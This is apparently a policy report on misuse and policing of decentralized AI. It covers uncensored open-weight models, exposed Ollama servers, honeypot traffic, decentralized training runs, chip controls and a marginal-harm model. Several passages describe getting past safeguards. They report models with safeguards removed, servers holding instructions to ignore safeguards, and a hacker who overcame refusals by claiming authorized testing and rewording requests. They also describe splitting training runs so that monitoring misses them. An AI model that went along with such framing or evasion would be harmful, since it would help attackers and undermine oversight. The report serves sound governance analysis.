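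The remaining control point is the download. Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. Removing them all would not affect copies that people had already downloaded or copies on other sites. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found a third of Hugging Face's uncensored models on five other platforms.

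### How many uncensored models there are, and who uses them

As of December 2026, no published study gives a misuse rate for a decentralized inference network. AI Horde's coordinator could calculate one by dividing the requests it blocks by the total, but dbzer0 gives neither number. On a network like Petals, nobody sees all the requests. Researchers have instead counted models without safeguards, applications that use them and servers that strangers can reach.

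Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected 8,608 model listings from Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored". He then tested some of these models, and some unmodified ones, on unsafe requests about crime, election disinformation and evading regulations. The unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests and the modified models with 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a user doesn't need especially powerful hardware.

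The study measured compliance with requests written for the test, so it doesn't show how often real users make such requests or whether the answers would help them commit a crime. The search terms also included "roleplay", which may have brought in models that nobody had modified to answer dangerous questions.

Lin and colleagues found even more models without proper safeguards, 11,598, by tracing how models on Hugging Face descended from one another. They tested a random 84 of these, and all were uncensored. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed versions of other models, and only about 2,950 were not. The 11,598 made up about 1.7% of the 700,000 language models that the site hosted in June 2024, but the team examined only 17,104 of those, so the true share could be higher.

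The three counts (6,500, 8,608 and 11,598) each used a different definition, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the number of such models has fallen.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these models. Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone starts a fresh cloud machine, and it doesn't report how many people made the downloads. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' study, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without moderation. Most people who downloaded it probably had ordinary uses in mind. Download counts do show that supply is concentrated, since the top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads of the models Sokhansanj studied.

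Lin and colleagues also identified the models behind 65 websites that advertised uncensored text generation, and found that 52 of the sites used at least one model without safeguards. Thirty-seven of those 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users. Journalists had reported that it offered prompts involving child sexual abuse, and the site had begun to remove them.

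Another 229 applications were free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers judged only 14 of these, or 6%, to be designed for malicious services, although the paper's summary refers to "hundreds of malicious applications". All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, which the researchers count as malicious even when the characters are adults. They found only 32 relevant listings on three underground forums.

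The authorities can reach most of these services. About 71% of the 52 websites charged for access, so most had an operator who needed a payment service as well as a host. Anyone can download the underlying model, but a website selling access to it still needs the permission of those providers.

### Servers open to strangers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The computer's owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and some do so without adding a password. Anyone who finds such a server can use its model at the owner's expense, so together these machines form an unintended inference network with no central operator.

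SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys scanned for such servers over 293 days and recorded 175,108 addresses in 130 countries (*Silent Brothers*). China accounted for a little over 30% (The Hacker News, 2026). More than a third of the addresses appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Since home connections often change addresses, the 175,108 total probably counts some machines several times. A search cited in *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found about 20,000 Ollama servers exposed at any one time.

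SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of all the addresses, or 0.9% if all 201 were among the 23,000 persistent ones. The count is a minimum because the scan could read only some servers' instructions, and a model modified to remove its safeguards wouldn't need such instructions. It covers how owners set up their servers, not how people used them. Nearly half of the servers could use tools, for instance to run code or contact other systems, which would make misuse more serious than if they could only write text.

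Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama to learn what strangers ask such servers. Between June 29 and September 20, 2026, the decoys received 56,063 requests to run a model. Of these, 19 (0.03%) were for harmful content, such as instructions for making methamphetamine. More than half were simple arithmetic questions, which visitors probably used to test whether the server worked.

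The 0.03% harmful share does not measure misuse on a working network, because the decoys had no model behind them and could answer only simple questions. Anyone who wanted a useful answer would soon have left. Most of the traffic also seems to have been automated, and one program repeating the same sum can send more requests than all human visitors combined. With half as many arithmetic questions and the same number of harmful requests, the harmful share would have been about 40% higher.

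Other requests to the decoys reveal more about what visitors wanted. Of the 3,832 attempts to download a model onto a decoy, 501 (13%) were for models with their safeguards removed. All the download attempts came from 45 addresses, so very few people may have made them. Some visitors tried to steal passwords or install software that mines cryptocurrency, which suggests that exposed AI servers attract people who want access to the machine itself as well as people who want to use the model.

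The researchers also found 172 instructions telling the model to pose as one of two more capable models. This could be because someone was selling access to exposed servers under a better model's name, though the study doesn't establish this.

If the owner leaves a debugging feature on, some llama.cpp servers show their most recent prompts to anyone who asks. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard found 117 such servers, some with prompts from real users (UpGuard, 2025). Fifty showed a standard test question and 44 had no prompt. The three with by far the longest prompts were all running sexual role-play.

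The company watched two of those three for a day and collected 952 different messages from 108 role-play scenarios. Five of the scenarios, or 4.6%, involved children. No real children appeared in the text, but UpGuard notes that such material may still be illegal.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what people do with unsupervised models, but the sample is very small. Two servers that specialize in sexual role-play can't represent self-hosted AI in general. The 4.6% is also a share of scenarios, and the share of messages could be quite different, because a single scenario accounted for 150 of the 952 messages. It also isn't clear how many people were involved, since forty messages an hour could come from a handful of users.

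### DIG AI

DIG AI is a chatbot that people can reach through Tor without an account. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports the claims of Resecurity, a security company that discovered the chatbot in September 2025. Resecurity's analysts got the chatbot to write malicious code and answer questions about explosives, and they confirmed that it could help produce CSAM. They also found advertisements for it on several darknet markets.

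These tests show what the tool could do. Resecurity reports that DIG AI had become popular with criminals and that its use was growing, but gives no number of users or requests. Some tasks took three to five minutes, which the company takes as a sign of limited computing power. Such delays would be unexpected in a service with many criminal users, unless demand had overwhelmed it.

The OECD's *DIG AI Darknet Tool Fuels Surge in Criminal AI-Driven Activities*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes further and blames the tool for "a surge in global criminal activity". The entry's only evidence for this is news coverage of the same claims.

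DIG AI isn't a decentralized network either, because it has an operator, who uses the name Pitch and also runs a darknet market. Pitch wrote in the announcement that the service is based on "ChatGPT Turbo". If that's true, the requests go to a model that OpenAI controls. Tor would hide the users and the chatbot's server, but OpenAI could still cut off the account.

### What AI companies see

Companies that run their own models can read requests, and several publish reports on the misuse they find. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations. The company banned the accounts it identified.

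Such reports are good evidence that capable offenders use supervised models. They don't show how common such misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to describe and miss an unknown number of others. Even a complete count would be hard to apply to a decentralized network, since people banned by a company have a particular reason to go there.

Suppose a company has a million users, 1,000 of whom misuse its model, and bans 500 of those 1,000. If all 500 move to a decentralized network with 9,500 lawful users, the network's misuse rate will be 5%, or 50 times the company's original rate, even though the total number of offenders hasn't increased. The move could still increase harm if the network answers requests that the company would have refused.

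### What rules on inference can reach

Most rules on powerful AI models depend on how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that this threshold and similar ones elsewhere put no duty on those who later run the model. He examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use.

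Ansari based the ratings on four vendors' evidence, and "in use" means only that a major provider has the basic technology, not that it would withstand a determined opponent. The methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a government that runs a model itself and has the resources to evade oversight.

The need for a cooperative company matters most for decentralized networks. A law could require a gateway like OpenRouter to check its customers' identities, filter prompts and keep records. Proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers usually concern training, where a few large clients sign long contracts. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and monitoring each one would intrude much more on privacy.

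On a network like Bittensor, the same law would have to apply to the miners and validators, or to whichever company provides the front end. On Petals, no single machine runs the whole model, so regulators would first have to decide which volunteer is responsible for an answer. Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage, because there is no provider to regulate.

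Modifying a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but Ansari notes that a platform's own filters can still work. AI Horde's prompt filter, for example, runs on the coordinator and works the same way whichever model a volunteer has installed.

Exposed servers are a different problem, because many of their owners probably never meant to let strangers in. About a third of the servers are on the networks of large cloud companies, which can contact the customer or disable the machine. Machines on home connections are harder to deal with, and SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers. But an owner who is unknowingly paying for strangers' requests has good reason to act on a warning, unlike the customers of a bulletproof host.

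## How decentralized training works and where it can be stopped

People who run open-weight models at home rely on someone else to train them, normally in a data center whose owner a government can identify. If people could train large models on machines scattered across the internet, governments might lose that point of control.

A training run spread across many sites still has a single point of control if one organization is in charge, which is why Kryś and colleagues don't count such runs as decentralized. Large companies already train across sites, partly because it is hard to supply enough electricity to one place. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. To stop either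 run, a court could have sent an order to a single company.

Most decentralized runs so far have had many contributors but also an organizer.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

A model learns in small steps. At each step the chips read a batch of text, work out how to change the parameters so that the model would predict that text better, and combine their changes. In a data center they do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Household connections are far too slow for that, so decentralized projects make the machines communicate less often:

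1. Every contributor starts with the same copy of the model and a share of the training text.
2. Each contributor's machine trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others.
3. The machine calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting point, compresses that difference and uploads it.
4. The contributors' software averages the uploaded differences and applies the result to the shared model.
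5. Everyone starts the next round from the merged model.

Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes. An uncompressed update is then 20 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes (1,600 seconds) to send at 100 megabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the machines exchange updates after every n steps, the share of time they spend training is

10n / (10n + 1,600).

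Exchanging updates after every step would leave the machines idle more than 99% of the time. If they exchanged updates every 500 steps instead, they would spend 76% of their time training, or 61% if downloading the merged model took another 27 minutes.

Compression helps even more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which contributors sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its rounded value and 12 for its position. The 64 changes therefore took 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 bits that 4,096 numbers take up at full precision. The software saved most of what it didn't send and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. In the example above, this would shrink the 20 gigabytes to about 270 megabytes and the upload to 22 seconds.

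This method produces a somewhat worse model, because copies that train separately drift apart and their average is less useful. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that going from one machine to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 machines would need about six times the computing of a centralized run to reach the same quality. No one has tested the method near that scale.

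All this assumes that each contributor can hold the whole model. Alternatively, each machine can hold a few layers, as Petals does when it runs a model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a test that split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 parts, each small enough for a single older data-center chip. The machines had to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, so the developers compressed these from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of equivalent machines in one data center.

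### The largest runs

Covenant-72B is the largest documented training run that people could join without approval, but each contributor had to supply at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Cruz, whose project competes with it, says that renting a machine with eight of these chips costs about $50 an hour and that almost no one can join on those terms. Each round used updates from up to 20 contributors, and at least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

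The contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as ordinary internet links, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. But at that speed, downloading 20 updates of about 2 gigabytes each would take more than ten minutes. The limit may apply to each of a contributor's eight chips, in which case a household connection would not have been enough.

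The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier runs, with Orion-100B and with a model that the open research project Marin began training in September 2026. A foundation donated the computing for Marin's model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The last column uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. For Marin's model, it counts only the 23 billion parameters that are active at any one time.

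| Run | Who supplied the machines | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | The developers, who rented them | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
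| Marin | One donor | 535 billion | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of a run. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used less than 1/700 as much computing, because its developers stopped after about two days due to the cost. At the speed they reached, training on as much text as Covenant-72B would have taken about four years. Orion-100B may not even have the most parameters, since Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, mentions a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines.

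Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, then still in training, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

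Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, a pace that would close the gap in about five and a half years. It doubts that the trend will last that long, because the projects would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. An AI network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could do 3 × 10²⁷. Bitcoin's contributors, unlike Folding@home's, expect to make money, so how much computing decentralized training can attract may depend largely on how well it pays.

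We can estimate the rent for Covenant-72B's computing power from its published settings. Each round counted updates from an average of 16.9 contributors and covered about 200 million tokens, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5,500 rounds, or about 80 days without interruptions. Including those whose updates didn't count, an average of 24.4 contributors were submitting work at any time. At $50 an hour each, they would have spent about $2.4 million in total.

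### What misuse would mean here

Misuse of decentralized training would mean making or altering a model for a harmful purpose when no party is able to refuse. Nobody appears to have published a count of such runs. Covenant-72B, Consilience and Orion-100B were all trained mainly on public web text.

At present a criminal would gain little by training a model from scratch this way. They would have to recruit about 20 people to contribute very expensive machines for months, when better open-weight models are free to download. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training would matter more if companies stopped publishing those models.

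Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. In July 2026, Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, reported using 14 consumer Macs and one data-center chip to improve a model at searching for information. The Macs generated practice attempts, and the chip used them to train the model. The model's first-try success rate rose from 29% to 63%. Someone could presumably use the same method to make a model better at breaking into computers.

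Generating practice attempts also suits a large network, because the machines can work with a slightly outdated copy of the model and don't have to wait for one another. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to have been worse than the model it started from, though decentralization may not have been the reason.

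But a person with 15 machines doesn't need a network of strangers, and the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face suggest that many people already adapt models on their own. Decentralized training therefore adds risk mostly through runs too large for one person or small group to afford.

Even in those runs, a contributor who wanted to refuse harmful work might see nothing to object to. A general-purpose model can help one user write a contract and another write a phishing email, and nobody can tell from the training text who the users will be.

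### Removing contributors

Police could seize contributors' machines or press the companies that rent them out. Contributors to Covenant-72B would have been harder to find than BitTorrent users. They exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, so they didn't have to connect to each other directly and could not see each other's internet addresses. Cloudflare presumably could have seen them.

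Removing a few contributors would have done little to stop the run. On average, about seven more contributors were submitting updates than the run used, and the organizers had designed the rewards so that newcomers would replace anyone who left. Every contributor also had the whole model, so those who remained could continue training. A run that splits the model across machines, as Orion-100B did, is more fragile. Only three machines held each part of that model, and losing all three for any one part would have halted training until others took over.

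*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) simulates how missing updates affect a small model whose parts train separately. The model's prediction error was 1.910 when every update arrived, 1.913 when 86% arrived in time, and 2.290 when 22% did. In a separate test where no updates arrived, the model learned nothing. The simulation ran on one chip, but the results suggest that police would have to remove most contributors to do serious damage.

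### The coordinator and the payments

Covenant-72B's coordinator, a program called a validator, is a more promising target. It tested contributors' updates on samples of text and chose which ones to merge. It gave a negative score to contributors whose updates improved the model more on random text than on their assigned text, which suggested copying. Without the validator, contributors would have had no agreed list of updates to merge. Cloudflare could also have closed the storage accounts, though contributors could probably have moved to another company.

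A fully peer-to-peer design would remove the coordinator as a choke point, but it is hard to build when anyone can join. Cruz's team opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks by participants. The team went back to testing much smaller models, and for Orion-100B it used only machines it had rented itself.

Contributors to Covenant-72B earned newly issued tokens on Bittensor, so whoever controlled those payments could influence the training run. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of suspending token payments to the company's subnets. Three people formally manage upgrades to the network, but Covenant's founder said Steeves effectively controlled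 them. Steeves responded to the departure without addressing the claims.

If the accusation is true, one person could cut off the payments for a supposedly permissionless project, and a government could pressure that person. But the model was already finished, so the dispute doesn't show whether losing the payments would have stopped the training run.

Payments for training on the same subnet soon resumed under a different project, Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that the project, led by Steeves, started from a small model on April 13, four days after Covenant announced its exit. Contributors privately train the best version so far and submit the result. If a submission is reliably better at predicting text than the current best, it replaces it and its owner collects the subnet's rewards.

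Steeves had spoken of training a trillion-parameter model. The project's model page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, describes a 10-billion-parameter model produced by a 70-day contest that ended in August, in which 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. The subnet replaced its training project within days, but four months later its new model was about a seventh the size of the old one.

### The finished file

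Covenant AI published the finished model, and versions saved partway through training, under a license that lets anyone reuse them. People can keep sharing these files after the original source disappears, as they do with films on BitTorrent.

Keeping the model private would also have been difficult. Each contributor needed a full copy to take part, so any of them could have leaked it. In systems where each machine holds only a few layers, a leaker would have to collect all the parts from different contributors.

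A takedown late in a training run would therefore achieve much less than the disruption suggests. If police stopped an 80-day run on day 75, contributors would still have a nearly finished model, and anyone with enough hardware could complete the training. Stopping it in the first week would leave them with very little.

### Whether spreading out training hides it

A developer who wanted to avoid the legal thresholds for training could divide a large run among several cloud companies, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Each company would see only a modest job. Frequent, regular traffic between the sites could reveal the run, but INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the intervals longer and less regular.

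*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and finds that spreading out a training run weakens some of them. When the cloud company cooperates, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. It is less accurate when the run is spread across several companies, and nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Power use is also harder to notice at many small sites. Training BLOOM, the model that Petals was built around, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. Over 20 sites, that would be about 7.5 kilowatts each, too little to stand out.

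A training run that anyone can join is difficult to keep secret because its organizers have to recruit strangers. Covenant-72B's contributors registered on a public blockchain, so authorities could easily have discovered that the run existed. Stopping it would have been harder. A company that secretly splits a run among cloud providers is harder to detect, but authorities can order it to stop once they find it.

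Splitting a training run also doesn't change how the law classifies the finished model. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the total, wherever the work took place. Covenant-72B is below it because its training used only about a twentieth of that amount. The total is hard to prove because, as Ansari finds, regulators in the EU, US and UK rely on figures that developers report themselves.

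### What controls on chips can still do

Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls and other limits on chips will remain important, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs. Scaling up Covenant-72B shows how much this constrains training runs of different sizes. The figures assume the same efficiency, an 80-day run and the same rent, and leave out the loss of quality from adding contributors.

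| Size of run | Chips in use | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 135 | $2.4 million |
| At the EU threshold (21 times larger) | 2,800 | $50 million |
| At the frontier (1,000 times larger) | 135,000 | $2.4 billion |

Assembling 135,000 advanced chips without a government noticing would be very hard. Export controls would do little to stop a run the size of Covenant-72B's, because contributors can rent the chips in countries where they are legal. The middle row is the difficult case because a token network worth billions of dollars might be able to pay $50 million, and the chips could belong to about 350 separate contributors. Reaching any given level of ability would also take fewer chips as training methods improve.

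Controls on new sales don't affect chips that people already own. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, which are NVIDIA chips from 2022. The largest data centers each had less than 2% of that stock. Orion-100B ran on A100s, which are older and rented for $1.25 an hour each. Ansari adds that export controls provide no way to check what buyers do with chips after a sale, or to detect chips that reach a banned buyer through another country.

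Governments could also make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large numbers of chips. Ansari thinks this could be done soon, but a customer could split the work among several companies unless the companies shared information. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover memory speed and the fast links between chips inside a machine. A design like Covenant-72B's still depends on those links, even though its contributors communicate over the internet.

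A more ambitious proposal is to build a meter into each chip that counts the chip's operations and stops it at a licensed limit. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But a meter would record only its own chip's share of a run, so regulators would also need to know which chips had worked together. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that getting enough metered chips into use would take another four, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If decentralized training kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured, it would reach the frontier near the low end of that range.

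## Which findings carry over to AI and which do not

A finding about Tor, file sharing or bulletproof hosting applies to AI networks only if its cause is also present there. For example, disappearing from search results is a serious problem for a booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks, because it needs a steady supply of new customers, whereas someone who uses an AI model to plan a break-in has no customers to lose. The table compares seven features that affected how well police did against the older networks.

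| Feature | Older networks | AI networks | Policing AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking part | An ordinary computer or cheap server | High for supplying the best models, low for using them | Easier against suppliers only |
| Visibility of hardware | Low | High for large training runs, low for running a model | Easier for training only |
| Need to be found by strangers | Sites need visitors | The network needs users, but a misuser needs nobody | Harder, though police can join the network |
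| Dependence on reputation | Vendors rely on reviews | Software checks the machines | Harder |
| Lasting object | Files that police can recognize | Often only a text that nobody else sees | Harder |
| Visibility to victims and investigators | Usually high | High for attacks, low for planning | Harder for planning |
| Substitutes | Other sites | Other networks, home use, companies' models | Harder, but each network matters less |

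### Cost and hardware

Running a large AI model takes much more hardware than sharing a film on BitTorrent, which anyone with a spare computer can do. Delphi Digital (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm that writes for investors, describes a demonstration by a project called c0mpute. The project split GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, across seven workstation graphics cards in six US states and produced about 30 tokens a second. An earlier project, Petals, produced about one token a second in 2022. Even at 30 tokens a second, an agent that had to write ten million tokens would need almost four days, and every card would have to stay online throughout.

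These costs fall mostly on the people who supply the machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that one attempt at a long attack on a simulated company network cost $46 at advertised prices with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. Pressure on suppliers might keep a network small, but prices like these won't deter many criminals.

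Hardware is easiest to detect when a lot of it is in one place. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. Power monitoring is another method, but nobody has published how often it wrongly flags other heavy computing as AI training. Neither method would detect seven graphics cards in different states. Hardware controls are therefore more promising against large training runs than they ever were against Tor or BitTorrent, but running a finished model is about as hard to notice as sharing files.

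### Customers, reputation and infiltration

A permissionless AI network has to let strangers find it, so police can also find it and contribute machines. Infiltrating the network this way could work better than it does on Tor if the network splits a model across volunteers' machines. Delphi Digital cites research that reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy from the numbers that machines pass to one another, so even volunteers in the middle of the chain can probably read requests.

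Suppose police run 5% of the machines, and each request starts at a machine chosen at random. For someone who sends 20 requests, the chance that at least one goes to a police machine first is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

That machine would receive the user's internet address along with the prompt. The user could prevent this by connecting through Tor or by choosing a network that offers private inference. The method would also expose lawful users' private questions to the police, which is far more intrusive than recording who offers a known illegal file.

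Police have less to gain from attacking reputations on AI networks than on darknet markets. The Hansa operation seems to have made some vendors lose their names and reviews, but people who send requests to an AI network have no reviews to lose. The machine owners do need to show that they are honest, but networks increasingly rely on technical checks instead of reviews. Dolphin, a network built by the developers of a family of uncensored models, samples the parameters loaded on each machine and makes owners build up a deposit that they can forfeit.

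### What abuse leaves behind

Police software finds people sharing CSAM by looking for known files. Asking an AI model for a phishing email produces no such file. A newly generated image isn't on any list of known files, and *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes other ways of detecting AI-generated CSAM as imperfect. Police could recognize a known model by its hash, but even slight further training would change the hash.

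Some misuse has victims who notice it. A company can detect a break-in, and researchers can count attacks on decoy machines, although neither can easily tell which model helped the attacker. But someone who is learning to grow a pathogen may harm nobody until it is too late to intervene.

Even a gatekeeper who can read every request may fail to recognize abuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man who broke into at least 14 companies using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He told the models he was doing authorized security testing. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Security researchers identified him because he had edited his résumé on the hacked machine he used for the attacks.

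That is one case, and a more careful hacker might never have been discovered. But it resembles the best-known Tor investigations, in which police mostly identified people through mistakes they made outside Tor. This is probably the enforcement finding that applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on how the network works.

### Substitutes

Attacks recovered within about six weeks of the first booter seizures because customers could switch to other services. People who misuse AI have even more choice, including thousands of uncensored models they can run at home and, as Uren's hacker found, the supervised models of large companies. Closing one AI network would therefore prevent little abuse, and opening one would add little.

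The exception is a dangerous model that is too large to run at home and that no hosting company will offer. A permissionless network might then be the only practical way for many people to use it, so the network's marginal risk depends heavily on how capable the available models are.

### How capable open-weight models are now

Unless someone leaks or steals a closed model, a permissionless network can offer nothing better than the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' scores on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the top open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the top model overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally capable models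 in private for longer.

In hacking, open-weight models seem to be further behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, matched that model's hacking ability to that of a closed model from four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The tests differ, so these figures don't show whether the gap is still shrinking.

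A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure at release, but it scored 32.2% in a government assessment of hacking ability by CAISI, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI calls the results preliminary. It also tested the US models with their safeguards turned off, so the gap would be smaller for a criminal who could use only the public versions.

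GLM-5.3 can do real damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it fixes that the developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes addressed and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who merely opened a malicious web page.

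GLM-5.3 is less reliable at longer operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had seen from an open model. Simulations may also overstate what a model can do against a well-protected company. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

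The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Rescorla points out that the danger depends on whether lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back, and on how much of it a model can supply. Models have outperformed experts at answering questions about laboratory technique, but that is different from carrying out the work.

### A model of added harm

The harm that a network adds in a year is roughly

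users × share who misuse it × harm per misuser × fraction that would not have happened anyway.

The last term is the fraction of harm that would not have happened without the tool, so it converts gross harm into marginal risk. If nine in ten misusers would have done the same damage with another tool, the fraction is 0.1.

The table shows two cases. Every number is invented except the 6.7%, which is the estimated share of Tor users who connect to onion services. In the first case, people use the network for spam and petty fraud. In the second, two people try to cause a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the expected damage is $100 million per person. Money is a crude measure of harm to people, but it lets us compare the cases.

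| | Common misuse, low harm | Rare misuse, extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who misuse the network | 6.7% (67,000 people) | 0.0002% (2 people) |
| Harm per misuser | $20 | $100 million |
| Fraction that would not have happened anyway | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added harm per year | $134,000 | $20 million |

The second network does about 150 times as much expected harm, although its misuse rate is more than 30,000 times lower.

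In the first case, a low misuse rate is reassuring. The harm rises and falls with the rate and would total only $2 million even if every user were a spammer. Researchers could also estimate the rate well enough by checking a few thousand users.

In the second case, we can learn almost nothing from a low rate. Suppose researchers check 10,000 users at random and find nobody planning a disaster. They would get this result 98% of the time if two in a million users were planning one. But they would still get it 5% of the time if 300 in a million were, and those 300 people would add $3 billion of harm a year. If one network had both kinds of misuse, ten more people planning disasters would raise its overall misuse rate only from 6.7002% to 6.7012%, but would raise its added harm from about $20 million to $120 million.

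A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. With the numbers in the table, the network would cause an extra disaster about once in 500 years, so ten years without one would be almost certain even if the danger were real. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) similarly cautions that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far isn't evidence of safety. That slightly overstates the point, because several years without a disaster are evidence against a high annual risk.

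The best kind of enforcement also differs between the cases. A takedown as effective as the first booter seizures would prevent only a few percent of a year's spam. In the rare case, a brief interruption would probably only delay the two people, but arresting one of them would halve the expected harm.

### Measuring what would have happened anyway

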